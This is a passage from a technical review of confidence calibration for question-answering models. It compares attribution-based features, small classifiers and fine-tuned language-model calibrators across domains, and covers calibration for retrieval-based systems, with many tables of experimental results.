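| HotpotQA → adversarial | 70.9 / 70.6 / 68.8 | 85.0 / 86.1 / 91.7 |
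| Adversarial → TriviaQA | 76.7 / 73.3 / 72.9 | 88.7 / 89.5 / 91.7 |
| Adversarial → HotpotQA | 75.7 / 75.1 / 71.4 | 87.5 / 88.9 / 91.9 |

A LIME calibrator trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA, or the reverse, kept 50% to 60% of the gain over MaxProb that it would have had with labels from the test domain. It beat the calibrator that used the seven earlier features by only 0.3 and 0.9 points. All three calibrators did worse than MaxProb when transferred to or from adversarial SQuAD, and the LIME calibrator did worst in all four cases. Attributions are therefore a risky input when the unseen domain produces a different kind of error. A rule that works against misleading sentences, such as distrusting answers that depend little on the question's proper nouns, may reject good answers to ordinary questions.

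In the mixed test, LIME features scored highest for all six pairs, and they also did so in three other tests where the outside half came from the known domain. Averaged over the six unseen pairs, the score was 91.8 with LIME, 88.6 with label counts, 88.4 with the seven features and 87.1 with MaxProb. Attributions improved the 2020 recipe's score by about three points, a larger gain than on TriviaQA or HotpotQA with labels from those domains.

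The most striking change between the two tests is on HotpotQA and adversarial SQuAD, where LIME goes from failing to beating MaxProb by 6.7 points. In the mixed test, the calibrator had more training data, including SQuAD questions, which resemble the adversarial ones apart from the added sentence. As with the 2020 mixtures, just telling the two halves apart also gives a good score, here about 88.5.

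### Repeats with other explanation methods

*CATfOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) applied the method to six datasets, again with RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and 500 examples for each calibrator. The only dataset not mentioned so far is BioASQ, which contains questions about biomedical research. LIME was too slow for so many experiments, so the paper replaced it with methods that use the network's internal calculations. Scaled attention measures the weight the network gives each token when combining information, adjusted for how much that weight affects the output. Integrated gradients adds up the answer's sensitivity to each token as the input changes from blank to real.

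| Calibrator's inputs | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 68.5 | 58.3 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| SHAP | 84.3 | 71.8 | 75.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| Scaled attention | 78.1 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 77.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 77.9 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 77.7 | 76.2 | 77.0 |

SHAP has a clear lead only on adversarial SQuAD. On the other five datasets, the methods are within about 1.3 points of one another, so a developer with access to the network can use one that needs much less computation. The gains over MaxProb look large, especially on TriviaQA, but the comparison doesn't include a calibrator that uses label counts without attributions. Some of the improvement probably comes from features other than the attributions.

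Adding up attributions by part of speech discards the words themselves. Sachdeva and colleagues tried to restore some of their meaning by giving the calibrator a compressed average of the hidden states of the most important tokens in the passage and answer. They tested this on three base models trained on extra questions written by language models. With SHAP attributions, this feature added about three points on adversarial SQuAD and at most 0.3 on any other dataset.

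The extra questions helped more widely than the explanations did. A base model trained on questions written by the language model Flan-UL2, using MaxProb as its only confidence score, beat the original model with SHAP features on five of the six datasets. It lost on adversarial SQuAD, 74.9 to 84.3. Part of its gain on the other five may come from more accurate answers.

Outside question answering, the evidence for attributions is weaker. Ye and Durrett took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and used it to detect paraphrases. Adding SHAP attributions to label counts raised the calibrator's accuracy from 71.8% to 73.5%. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test in which accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 67.4%.

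### The cost of an explanation

The method needs 2,048 model runs per question, about 68 times as many as the dropout average with 30 runs. Computing the features for 500 training examples alone takes about a million runs. Ye and Durrett acknowledge that this is a lot of computation and say that the method suits developers who pay for access to a model but not for each query.

Even this many runs may not give stable attributions. Yang and colleagues used KernelSHAP, the usual way of estimating SHAP values, to explain a BERT sentiment classifier's predictions on restaurant reviews. They repeated this several times on the same reviews, changing only the random choice of which words to mask, and compared how each repetition ranked the words by importance.

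| Masked versions per review | Time per review | Rank correlation between runs | Words shared by two top-five lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 seconds | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 33 seconds | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | 123 seconds | 0.63 | 3.7 |

Two runs with 2,000 masked versions, about as many as Ye and Durrett used, agreed on only half of the five most important words. Agreement was worse for longer texts, and question answering passages are often long. Summing attributions over many words should cancel some of this noise, which may be why the features work anyway. But a question often has just one proper noun, whose attribution is a single noisy estimate. The noise may also help explain why SHAP added so little in the paraphrase test.

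Yang and colleagues made the attributions faster to compute by training a second BERT model to predict them directly from the text. Training required several thousand examples with precomputed attributions, after which the model took less than 50 milliseconds per text. Its attributions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with a slow but stable estimate on the reviews, and 0.42 on pairs of sentences. In the paraphrase test, the calibrator reached 68.0% accuracy with these attributions, slightly better than with KernelSHAP. For question answering, a developer would have to train such a predictor for each base model.

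### Whether the attributions are faithful

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the base model used to reach its answer. Masking is an imperfect test of this because text full of mask symbols is unlike the model's usual input. The answer's probability may change mainly because the input is strange, rather than because a particular word is missing. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) corrects a model's outputs for this bias and then recomputes the LIME attributions. For a medical question put to GPT-4o-mini, the correction raised the importance of "hematuria", a telltale symptom in that case, and lowered that of "suprapubic", a word for a region of the body.

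A common way to measure faithfulness is to mask the words with the highest attributions and see how far the answer's probability falls. On adversarial SQuAD, Sachdeva and colleagues found a smaller drop with SHAP (0.34) than with integrated gradients (0.38), so SHAP was less faithful by this measure, yet the calibrator scored much higher with it. The measure also relies on masking, so it has the same weakness as the attributions it is supposed to check.

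A calibrator can use unfaithful attributions as long as they correlate with the model's errors. Faithfulness matters more if a developer wants to know why the system abstained. It may also matter more when the domain changes, because a side effect of masking may not correlate with errors in the same way in a new kind of text.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution explains only how the model reached its answer, not whether the answer is correct. A model can use the right name in the question, find the right sentence and still pick the wrong date from it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit, though it uses "attribution" to mean identifying whether an answer came from the supplied text or the model's memory. Relying on the wrong source raised the risk of error by 30% to 70%, but relying on the right one did not guarantee a correct answer.

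### Attribution features since 2025

Little recent work uses attributions to predict whether an answer is correct, and nobody seems to have directly followed up Ye and Durrett's experiments on unseen domains. One reason is the computation required. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) says that SHAP remains underexplored for classification with large language models largely because it takes so many model runs. Random sampling of answers is another obstacle, because the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values assume that the same input always gives the same output (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, *llmSHAP*, 2025).

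The most closely related method uses a calculation inside the network instead of masking. In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied answers that language models write from retrieved passages. A language model builds up its prediction of the next token layer by layer. They converted the internal state before and after each component into a probability for the token the model went on to produce, and credited the component with the difference. These differences add up exactly to the final probability. They then estimated how much of attention's share came from the question, the passage, the earlier part of the answer and the current token by dividing it in proportion to the attention weights, which gives only an approximation.

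This gives seven numbers per token. Lu and colleagues averaged them within each of 18 part-of-speech tags, much as Ye and Durrett had done. They then trained boosted decision trees on the 126 averages to predict whether the answer contained anything inconsistent with the passage. This differs from predicting correctness, since an answer can match a passage that is wrong.

On the benchmark RAGTruth, the AUROC was 0.82 for answers from Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.79 for the better of two rival methods. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.91 and 0.84. Grouping by part of speech beat a plain average over all words in all seven comparisons, with gains of 2 to 5 points of F1 on RAGTruth. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) explains that this is likely because the many linking words in a plain average dilute the passage's contribution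 to the words that carry the content.

The method took about 20 seconds per answer on one GPU, though a machine with more memory could process all the tokens at once. It also requires access to the network's internals, which Ye and Durrett's version does not. The warning signs also differed between models. A large contribution from the network's final normalisation step to the numbers in an answer suggested that the answer was unsupported in Llama2-7B but supported in Llama2-13B. A classifier trained on one base model may therefore mislead when applied to another, even one from the same family.

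In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) applied attributions to single steps of reasoning. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with substitutes whose internal features are easier to interpret, then traced which features influenced which others as the model wrote each step. A classifier predicted whether the step was correct from properties of the resulting graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

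| Test task | Best rival score, AUROC | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 45.8 to 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 55.1 to 69.6 | 90.5 |
| School mathematics problems | 62.6 | 70.2 | 44.4 to 57.0 | 70.6 |

The classifier did well on the task it was trained on but usually did worse than the best competing method on other tasks. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, but this doesn't show how well the classifier handles unseen tasks, because it had trained on every task it was tested on. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as requiring too many resources for practical use and present it as a tool for studying errors.

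It did provide a more direct check on faithfulness than masking does. In one problem, $7\times((5+9)+7)$, the model multiplied 7 by 14 before finishing the sum in brackets. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak. Both examples were hand-picked, but in each the attribution had identified a cause of the error.

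## Is a small model on a few features better than a fine-tuned transformer that reads the text?

A small model on a few features is better than a fine-tuned transformer the size of BERT. In 2022, a random forest with a handful of inputs ranked answers far better than a BERT model that read the text. Fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters have since become good calibrators, partly because they contain enough knowledge to recognise many wrong answers. But the main experiments on them did not include a random forest, so the size of their advantage is unknown.

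A random forest on seven numbers has little to learn, and the 2020 version needed only 3,200 training examples. But it gives two questions the same score whenever their probabilities and lengths match, whatever the questions are about. A transformer reads the words, so it could learn that a place name is a bad answer to a question beginning with "when". However, BERT-base has about 110 million weights, too many to determine from a few thousand right-or-wrong labels. It may memorise which training questions were answered wrongly instead of learning to recognise wrong answers.

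### Choosing among small classifiers

The type of small classifier hardly matters. Kamath and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, and a small neural network. They describe both as slightly worse than the random forest but give no figures.

Zhang and colleagues report figures for calibrators that combined the question-and-passage embedding with the earlier features. On datasets outside the calibrator's training data, boosted trees (XGBoost) correctly classified 65.4% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 64.7% for logistic regression and 64.6% for a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. They label this comparison as the version trained with Natural Questions, but the XGBoost figures match those they report elsewhere for HotpotQA.

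In the HotpotQA version, adding the embedding to the earlier features raised XGBoost's accuracy from 61.2% to 65.4%, a gain about five times the difference between the best and worst classifiers. Improving the inputs is therefore a better use of a developer's limited time than choosing a classifier. All the XGBoost calibrators trained within a few minutes, even with hundreds of inputs.

### A transformer that reads only the question

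Garg and Moschitti (2021), in *Will this Question be Answered?*, used a transformer for a different purpose, to save computation. Many systems search a large collection of documents, split them into passages or sentences and score hundreds of candidates before deciding whether to abstain. On ASNQ, a version of Natural Questions in which the system picks a whole sentence as its answer, the system had to abstain on 88.8% of questions to reach 90% accuracy on the rest, and it did all this work before each abstention.

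They trained RoBERTa to predict, from the question $q$ alone, the confidence that the system would give its best answer. If $M(q,s)$ is the system's score for candidate $s$, the filter $F$ minimises

$$\bigl(F(q)-\max_{s}M(q,s)\bigr)^2.$$

A second version predicts only whether the score will exceed the system's threshold. Neither version needs anyone to label answers as right or wrong, so training data is easy to get. The training data for one system came from a million questions people had asked Amazon's assistant Alexa.

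They compared the filter with two others. One predicted whether the system's answer would be correct, so it is a calibrator whose only input is the question. The other predicted whether people would consider the question well formed. The table gives the share of ASNQ questions that each filter removed, with the fall in recall in brackets. Recall is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly.

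| System's threshold | Filter predicts confidence, % | Filter predicts correctness, % | Filter predicts good form, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.9 (2.7) | 1.0 (0.2) | 0.9 (0.4) |
| 0.6 | 33.5 (5.3) | 22.3 (5.0) | 0.9 (0.4) |
| 0.7 | 47.1 (6.4) | 38.5 (6.2) | 1.0 (0.2) |
| 0.9 | 86.0 (5.1) | 84.4 (4.8) | 0 (0) |

At a threshold of 0.6, the first filter removed 50% more questions than the correctness filter, for almost the same loss of recall. Garg and Moschitti conclude that confidence is easier to predict from a question than correctness. A confidence score also contains more information than a yes-or-no label, since it separates near misses from hopeless cases. At 0.9, the two filters perform almost equally, perhaps because the system answers so few questions that most are safe to remove.

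On the Alexa questions, a larger filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed 45.8% of questions and lowered recall by 4.9 points. In a timing test on ASNQ, removing 20% of questions cut the running time from 531 to 433 seconds.

The filter learns to imitate the system's confidence, even where that confidence is misplaced, so it cannot correct overconfidence. It also depends on familiar names. It let through "Was Jennifer Lopez a cheerleader for the Lakers?", which the system then declined to answer, and removed "Does Ahsoka Tano appear in the Mandalorian?", which the system would have answered. This suggests the filter would work less well in a new domain with many unfamiliar names, but Garg and Moschitti left tests across domains to future work.

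### The 2022 comparison

Varshney and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the BERT era. They trained BERT-base models on six source datasets covering three tasks, and tested each on new source data, on other datasets for the same task, and on adversarial data. For each model they built three calibrators:

- a random forest that predicts whether the answer is right, from the same features as in 2020 for question answering, and from text lengths, label probabilities and the predicted label for the other tasks;
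- a random forest that predicts a number, $0.5+p/2$ for a right answer and $0.5-p/2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is MaxProb, so that a confident error gets the lowest target;
- a second BERT-base model that reads the input text instead of the features.

The two forests scored within one point of each other in 17 of 18 comparisons, so the table shows only the first. The scores are AURC multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

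| Source dataset (task) | Source data: MaxProb / forest / BERT | Outside data: MaxProb / forest / BERT | Adversarial data: MaxProb / forest / BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (question answering) | 6.7 / 6.2 / 14.7 | 46.7 / 45.9 / 60.3 | 33.7 / 33.3 / 47.9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 2.0 / 2.0 / 4.2 | 31.7 / 31.1 / 38.3 | 60.9 / 61.2 / 60.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrased sentences) | 6.1 / 6.2 / 13.4 | 40.5 / 39.8 / 39.8 | 63.9 / 65.0 / 64.2 |
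| SNLI (inference) | 2.8 / 2.6 / 7.0 | 23.3 / 22.5 / 34.7 | 32.4 / 33.0 / 40.7 |
| MNLI (inference) | 5.5 / 5.2 / 13.5 | 16.5 / 14.2 / 26.1 | 28.4 / 29.6 / 35.8 |
| DNLI (inference in dialogue) | 7.4 / 3.9 / 5.5 | 53.6 / 52.4 / 53.6 | 51.9 / 52.9 / 58.1 |

The forest beat MaxProb on outside data for all six sources, but only by 0.6 to 2.3 points, and by 0.8 points for question answering. Varshney and colleagues call such gains negligible, given that a calibrator, unlike MaxProb, needs held-out data and hand-made features. In 2020, a calibrator trained only on SQuAD gained 1.3 points on mixtures of SQuAD and outside questions. Such mixtures leave a calibrator more room to improve because it can score the two kinds of question differently.

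On adversarial data, the forest did worse than MaxProb for five of the six sources and slightly better for the sixth, question answering. The paper's main text says that every method did worse than MaxProb on adversarial data, but its detailed results contradict this for SQuAD.

The largest gain came from one feature, the predicted label. A model trained on DNLI was right 94% of the time when it predicted "entailment", 91% for "contradiction" and only 76% for "neutral". The forest used the label to give "neutral" predictions lower scores, which almost halved AURC on DNLI. On other inference datasets the gain shrank to 1.2 points, probably because the error rates for each label were different.

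The BERT calibrator did worse than MaxProb in 14 of the 18 comparisons. For question answering on outside data, it was hardly better than chance, with an AURC of 60.3. A random ordering has an expected AURC equal to the base model's error rate, and the similar BERT model in the 2020 experiments got 61% of questions wrong on these five datasets.

Varshney and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of right and wrong cases are too similar for BERT to separate them. But their test changed the inputs as well as the classifier. The forest received the base model's probabilities, while the BERT calibrator received only the input text, apparently without the answer. Without probabilities among its inputs, the 2020 forest had also done worse than MaxProb. The comparison shows that text is a poor substitute for probabilities, but it doesn't test whether a transformer given both would lose to a forest.

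Training only on source data, without the 2020 mixture, was also a handicap. It probably hurts a calibrator that reads text more than one that reads seven numbers, because a new domain changes the vocabulary, but a second answer that scores close to the first still suggests the model may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' calibrator with generic BERT embeddings did beat MaxProb on new datasets after training on two datasets.

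### Larger models and more varied training

The first sign that model size might change the result came in the same year. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to predict from a question whether they could answer it. The largest had 52 billion parameters, nearly 500 times as many as BERT-base. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share that were right as the target. They added an extra output for this prediction and trained the whole network.

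The table gives AUROC for separating questions that the 52-billion-parameter model usually answered correctly from the rest. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the missing last word of a passage. Neither training set included GSM8K.

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
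| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The last row nearly matches the 2020 test of whether outside examples help on an unseen domain, and again they do. The gain is large, but much of it may come from the similarity between arithmetic and school mathematics. Confidence levels on GSM8K were still wrong. The model was mostly underconfident after training on trivia and overconfident after training on all four tasks. Ranking on the other unfamiliar tasks generally improved with model size, from 800 million parameters upwards.

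These models could also use text in ways that a forest with seven inputs could not. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it could answer a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although no training question had come with an article. Hints towards GSM8K solutions also raised confidence, even when they were incorrect, though correct hints raised it more.

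### Training on the records of many models

Xiao and colleagues gave the calibrator the answer as well as the question. They collected free-form responses to MMLU questions from eight language models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. A judge model with access to the reference answers marked each response right or wrong. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the question, the response, the name of the model that wrote it and the judge's mark. The confidence score is the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the response is correct.

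Each base model supplied about 10,000 training examples. Fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate Qwen3-8B calibrator on each base model's answers alone. They also tried Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning, giving it five similar past questions in the prompt, each marked as answered correctly or incorrectly.

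| Calibrator | Judging Llama3.1-8B: AUROC / ECE | Judging Gemma3-27B: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked "yes" or "no" | 0.807 / 0.219 | 0.707 / 0.197 |
| Qwen3-32B with five past examples | 0.862 / 0.103 | 0.796 / 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on that model's answers | 0.857 / 0.017 | 0.811 / 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' answers | 0.890 / 0.023 | 0.865 / 0.029 |

The pooled calibrator had a higher AUROC than the single-model calibrator for all eight base models, by 0.041 on average. For Gemma3-27B, the single-model calibrator classified 79.6% of responses correctly, hardly more than the 78.8% it would get by calling every response right. The pooled calibrator classified 83.6% correctly. In an abstention test with Llama3-70B, the pooled calibrator allowed 10.8% more coverage at 5% risk than the single-model one.

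Part of the pooled calibrator's advantage comes from more training. It had eight times as many examples as the single-model calibrator and took eight times as many steps. When Xiao and colleagues trained both until they began to overfit, the gap in AUROC for Llama3.1-8B narrowed from 0.033 to 0.018. With that extra training, the single-model calibrator reached 0.894, slightly above the pooled calibrator's 0.890 in the main experiment.

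The pooled calibrator also works on models whose answers it has never seen. On Phi-3-mini, a small model left out of its training, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a calibrator trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. On Qwen3-32B, the two calibrators did equally well. A developer who switches to a new base model may therefore not have to collect new labels.

### What the calibrator uses

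The gains in accuracy from adding the chosen option and then the full response also appear in AUROC, here for judging Llama3.1-8B.

| Calibrator's inputs | Trained on Llama3.1-8B only | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Xiao and colleagues argue that pooling mainly helps the calibrator use its own knowledge, because adding the option raised classification accuracy more for the pooled version. By AUROC, however, adding the option helps both versions about equally, and the pooled calibrator's lead is widest when it sees only the question. Pooled records may therefore be most useful for learning which questions are hard for language models in general.

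The calibrator relies only slightly on the base model's identity. In the version with the question and option, removing the model's name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

### No clear advantage in judging oneself

If a language model had private information about its own errors, it would be its own best calibrator. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge their own and each other's answers. Qwen correctly judged 84.4% of Llama's answers, while Llama correctly judged only 80.7% of its own. Qwen is the stronger model on MMLU, so it can detect errors that Llama misses.

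To remove that advantage, they hid the responses and asked for a prediction from the question alone. The two models then had almost the same accuracy on each target. But accuracy is a weak test here, because all four results were within a point of what a calibrator would get by always predicting "right". AUROC is more informative. Across three pairs of models of similar size, the model predicting itself had the higher AUROC in three of six comparisons, as expected by chance.

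Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data to predict their own success on TriviaQA. Each model was slightly more confident on questions that only it got right than on questions that only the other got right. Average confidence was 46% versus 41% for one model, and 48% versus 41% for the other.

These results are compatible because two capable models often succeed and fail on the same questions, and a small advantage on the rest barely affects the overall score. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), which used probes of hidden states, likewise found little or no advantage for self-judgement on full test sets. A developer can therefore choose a calibrator based on its ability and cost, and it doesn't have to be a copy of the base model.

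### From exam questions to trivia

Transferring the calibrator to a new dataset was harder than transferring it to a new base model. Xiao and colleagues took the calibrator trained on MMLU and tested it on Llama3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA.

| Calibrator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked "yes" or "no" | 0.839 | 0.155 |
| Trained on TriviaQA, one model | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on MMLU, eight models | 0.896 | 0.105 |
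| The same, corrected with 5% of the TriviaQA labels | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The calibrator still ranked answers well after the transfer, but its confidence levels were no longer accurate. The correction fits a spline, a smooth curve that maps the calibrator's score to the observed rate of right answers. Five per cent of the labels is about 700 questions, compared with the 10,000 used to train the TriviaQA calibrator.

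Like rescaling MaxProb, the correction hardly changes the ranking within one dataset. It matters when the developer sets a threshold in advance, such as 0.8, or applies one threshold to both exam questions and trivia. It requires labels from the new dataset, so it can't help with an unseen domain. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, so good ranking across these two datasets doesn't guarantee good ranking across datasets that differ more.

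Training on both datasets together improved AUROC on each by 0.005 to 0.011, but on TriviaQA it also raised the calibration error for Llama3.1-8B from 0.029 to 0.046. The AUROC gains show that adding a second domain need not harm the ranking on the first. However, the researchers did not test the joint calibrator on a third domain, which is the setting that matters for the 2020 recipe.

### Why the result changed

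The 2022 calibrator and the model it judged were both BERT-base, so the calibrator had no more knowledge than the model. A modern calibrator can use its own factual knowledge to recognise a false answer. More capable models were better calibrators when Xiao and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma3 to judge the answers of the smallest. The 4-billion-parameter model classified 68.7% of the answers correctly, the 12-billion model 81.7% and the 27-billion model 83.1%.

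A calibrator can be useful even when it is weaker than the base model. The 8-billion-parameter calibrator improved on the confidence scores of models with 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters. It also reached an AUROC of 0.78 for Llama3.1-8B when given only the question, so part of its skill doesn't depend on checking the answer. If the calibrator is the larger model and knows the answer, however, it is sensible to use it in place of the base model.

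The calibrators also differed in their inputs and amount of training data. The later one read the answer and learned from about 80,000 marked responses from eight models. The experiments do not separate these changes from the increase in size, so they cannot show how much of the improvement a BERT-sized calibrator would achieve with the same inputs and data.

The baselines also changed. MaxProb was already a good score for short spans, but the untrained confidence scores in the later experiments were sometimes very poor, so a calibrator had more room to improve. Llama3-70B's judgement of its own MMLU answers, for example, had an AUROC of 0.584. Xiao and colleagues also did not train a forest on token probabilities and response lengths. The failure of text-reading calibrators in 2022 is no longer a reason to avoid them, but a developer with access to good probabilities should still test a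 small model on a few features first.

### Where small classifiers still make sense

The clearest reason to choose a small model on a few features is that it needs less compute. The Qwen3-8B calibrator needs a graphics processor and takes about 0.125 seconds per response, or a little over seven minutes for 3,511 responses. That adds little to the compute needed to run a 70-billion-parameter base model, but a lot to that of a BERT-sized model that extracts spans. The untrained Qwen3-32B with past examples in its prompt takes 2.6 seconds per response, about 20 times as long, because it reads more text and writes out its reasoning. Xiao and colleagues note that evaluating this prompted model once takes more compute than training a single-model calibrator.

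Small classifiers also need fewer labels. Ye and Durrett trained useful forests on 500 examples, while the Qwen3-8B calibrator used 20 times as many from each base model. Small classifiers are also easier to tune. Fine-tuning a language model as a calibrator involves finding settings such as batch size by trial, and each trial means training the model again. With a batch size of 1, Xiao and colleagues' calibrator for Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 81.0% and a calibration error of 0.146. With a batch size of 16, accuracy fell to 79.2% and calibration error fell to 0.025.

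A small classifier can still use text if another model first converts it into numbers. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a transformer encodes the context, the question and the answer separately, which gives three vectors of 768 numbers. Logistic regression, a random forest of 1,000 trees and XGBoost then each use all 2,304 numbers to predict whether the answer is correct. This design needs no access to the base model's internals or probabilities. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by three to one, so the wrong ones get more weight in training.

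On some tasks, a random forest can predict whether a language model is right from the text of its reasoning alone. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) studied models that label what teachers and students say in class. A random forest given the reasoning text predicted whether the label was right with 81.1% accuracy, ahead of gradient-boosted trees at 78.3%. The reported precision and recall imply that the two classes were nearly equal in size, so always guessing the more common one would have scored only about 54%. One incorrect label came with hedged wording such as "might not be", while a correct one came with a direct description of what the teacher did. A forest can learn such patterns of phrasing with no knowledge of teaching, but they would not help it detect a wrong answer written as confidently as a right one.

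## What changes when the system must first find its evidence?

In most of the BERT-era experiments, the base model received a passage that contained the answer. Search engines and assistants usually start with only a question. A retriever finds the best-matching passages in a large collection, such as Wikipedia, and a reader then extracts or writes an answer from them. The retriever can miss the evidence and the reader can misuse it, so a confidence score has to account for both kinds of error.

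The reader's probabilities do not reliably indicate a failed search. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, give the example of a question about what is in a Pat O'Brien hurricane, a cocktail. The retriever returned a passage on "sucker holes", short spells of fine weather, and the system answered "good weather" with a confidence of 0.49. The researchers attribute such overconfidence to training the reader only on passages that contained the answer. The retriever's confidence in the passage was 0.99, so it did not indicate the failure either.

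### Normalising the scores

In dense passage retrieval (DPR), a common design, a neural network turns the question and every passage into vectors, and the retriever picks the passages whose vectors have the highest dot products with the question vector. The reader, a BERT model, computes a passage score for each retrieved passage and start and end scores for its words. These raw scores are not probabilities, but they can be converted into probabilities in several ways.

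Si and colleagues compared two. Pipeline normalisation picks the passage with the highest passage score and applies the softmax only to the spans in it. Joint normalisation applies the softmax to the best spans of all the passages at once. The span from word $s$ to word $e$ in passage $i$ then gets the probability

$$\frac{\exp\bigl(z^{\text{psg}}_i+z^{\text{start}}_{i,s}+z^{\text{end}}_{i,e}\bigr)}{\sum_{(i',s',e')}\exp\bigl(z^{\text{psg}}_{i'}+z^{\text{start}}_{i',s'}+z^{\text{end}}_{i',e'}\bigr)},$$

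where each $z$ is a raw score and the sum covers ten spans from each of ten passages.

Suppose two passages have passage scores of 2.0 and 1.8. Each contains a strong span, whose start and end scores total 6, and a weak span, whose scores total 3. Pipeline normalisation ignores the second passage and gives the best span a probability of 0.95. Joint normalisation gives it 0.52, because the second passage has a candidate that is almost as good. The lower probability makes sense if the two strong spans are different answers. If they are the same answer, the formula still splits the probability between them, so a system has to add the two probabilities to benefit from the passages' agreement.

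On Natural Questions, expected calibration error was 48.2% with pipeline normalisation and 27.1% with joint normalisation, although the two versions were about equally accurate (34.1% and 32.9%).

### The first calibrators for open retrieval

Zhang and colleagues describe their 2021 experiments as the first study of calibration in this setting, though Dhuliawala's group made a similar claim a year later. Zhang's base models were a DPR system, which chose its answer from 100 retrieved passages, and T5-small, a language model that generated an answer from the question alone.

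The calibrators were boosted trees. For DPR, their inputs were the passage and span scores, either raw or normalised. The fullest version added the embedding of the question and passage, and the average of the vectors for the answer's first and last words. For T5, the basic input was the answer's likelihood, which is the product of its token probabilities.

| Base model (accuracy) | Calibrator's inputs | Answers classified correctly, % | AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy, % |
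|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (41.0%) | Raw scores | 65.9 | 65.2 | 10.4 |
| DPR (41.0%) | Normalised scores | 72.2 | 74.5 | 28.9 |
| DPR (41.0%) | Normalised scores and embeddings | 77.3 | 78.7 | 30.5 |
| T5 (25.5%) | Likelihood | 89.3 | 86.6 | 10.4 |
| T5 (25.5%) | Likelihood and embedding | 91.6 | 92.9 | 11.3 |

Normalising the scores almost tripled DPR's coverage, while the embeddings added only 1.6 points. Raw scores are not comparable across questions, and multiplying them, as the paper describes, can make this worse because two negative scores have a positive product.

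The T5 calibrator classified far more answers correctly than the DPR calibrator, but the T5 system could answer far fewer questions. Because 74.5% of T5's answers were wrong, a calibrator could reach 74.5% accuracy by rejecting all of them. T5's low accuracy also limits coverage. Even if its answers were ranked perfectly, T5 could answer only 31.9% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for DPR.

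But that doesn't fully explain a coverage of 11.3%. A calibrator that misclassifies 8.4% of answers could at worst reject that many right ones. It would still accept the other right answers, which cover 17.1% of questions, with no errors. If some of its mistakes were accepting wrong answers instead, it would accept even more questions. Coverage as low as 11.3% would require the answers it is most confident in to be hardly more accurate than the others it accepts, which is unlikely with an AUROC of 92.9. The T5 coverage figures may therefore be too low.

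The calibrators probably also saw too few errors, since the base models had apparently trained on the same questions.

### Using the calibrator to choose the answer

A calibrator can also score several candidate answers to one question and replace the reader's choice. Zhang's group tried this with 1,000 candidates per question, ten from each passage. Exact match rose from 41.0% to 41.4%, and the share of questions with a right answer among the top five rose from 57.8% to 59.0%. Much of the gain came from the normalised scores, which reached 41.2% and 58.6% without embeddings. With raw scores, exact match fell to 10.3%.

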